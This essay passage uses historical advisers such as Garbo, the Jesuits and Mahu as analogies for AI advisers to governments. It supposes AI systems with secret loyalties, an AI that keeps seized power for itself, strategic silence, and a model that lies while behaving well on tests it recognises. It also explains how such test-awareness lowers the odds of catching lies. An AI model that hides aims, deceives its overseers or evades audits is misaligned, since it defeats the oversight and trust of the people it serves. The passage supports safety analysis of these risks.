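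The trouble over Yang's exhalations shows how such a check can work. Yang ran the Bureau with a Manchu official called Mahu. When Yang fell ill, Mahu feared that he would have to answer for the missing exhalations himself, so he made Yang write a statement for the emperor, which contained the excuse that infuriated the court. Mahu acted to protect himself rather than the calendar, but he still exposed Yang. An AI system in Mahu's post might not have had that fear, or might have followed an instruction to keep quiet.

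Davidson and colleagues recommend that developers audit their systems for secret loyalties and share their strongest systems with several groups. They also recommend that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent providers, which has the same advantage as consulting several oracles.

The dangers from ambitious people and from AI with its own aims could also combine. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *AI-enabled coups* argued that anyone who attempted such a coup would have to trust the AI to seize power for them, and couldn't easily use other people to control it. A system with a different aim could then keep the power for itself. This is plausible, but it requires a far more capable and independent system than one that answers a president's questions.

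*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that scenarios of gradual disempowerment assume uninterrupted technological progress. This matters because these scenarios require many steps. If unemployment or unrest led governments to halt development halfway, people might keep the jobs and offices that would let them reverse course. The objection is weaker against the narrower worry about shared advice. Existing models can forecast and persuade, so many governments could come to depend on the same one even if progress stopped now.

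### How the precedents exaggerate the danger

This comparison includes the Jesuits, Columbus and Garbo because they had both knowledge and goals of their own. Most expert advisers never become famous for betraying anyone. The Brahman and Arab astronomers who served Chinese emperors for centuries before the Jesuits were also foreigners with their own religions, but few people outside the history of astronomy have heard of them. Anyone who judged foreign experts by Garbo would badly overestimate how often they are spies.

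We know that the aim existed in all three cases, but we don't yet know whether any current AI system has a stable aim that nobody chose. In Yang's inequality, the cases help us estimate *L*, the harm that an informed adviser can do, but they help very little with *p* for an AI.

Garbo's favourite trick of giving warnings too late would also be harder for an AI to use, because it depended on slow post and an inattentive radio operator. A chatbot that answers within seconds can't use slow delivery as an excuse, although it could still stay silent until somebody asked the right question.

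The largest difference is that people can inspect an AI system in ways no court could inspect an adviser. Kangxi presumably never read the letter in which Magalhães celebrated the Jesuits' success. According to Cullen's outline, Magalhães also told colleagues in Macao and Canton in this letter that the court had refused a Dutch request for trading rights and had treated a Portuguese embassy well. This was far from the revolt Yang alleged, but the emperor might have wanted to know that his astronomers were reporting on his diplomacy to a Portuguese port. A government that runs its own AI system can keep everything the system writes, including its messages to other systems.

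It can also ask the same question many times. The Germans couldn't make 100 copies of Garbo and give each a slightly different invasion to report on. Suppose an AI model lies in 5% of conversations in which a lie would serve its aim. Researchers who staged 100 such conversations, on questions whose answers they already knew, would have a

1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ = 99.4%

chance of catching at least one lie. A human adviser who lied as rarely might betray a king once in a lifetime and never be found out.

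The calculation assumes that the model can't tell a staged conversation from a real one. If it recognized nine tests in ten and behaved well in those, the chance of catching a lie would fall to about 39%. The researchers would also have to guess which situations give the model something to gain, and auditors who can only ask questions have missed loyalties that other researchers planted. More realistic tests would help, as would examining the model's internal workings. German intelligence had no comparable way to examine a man in London.
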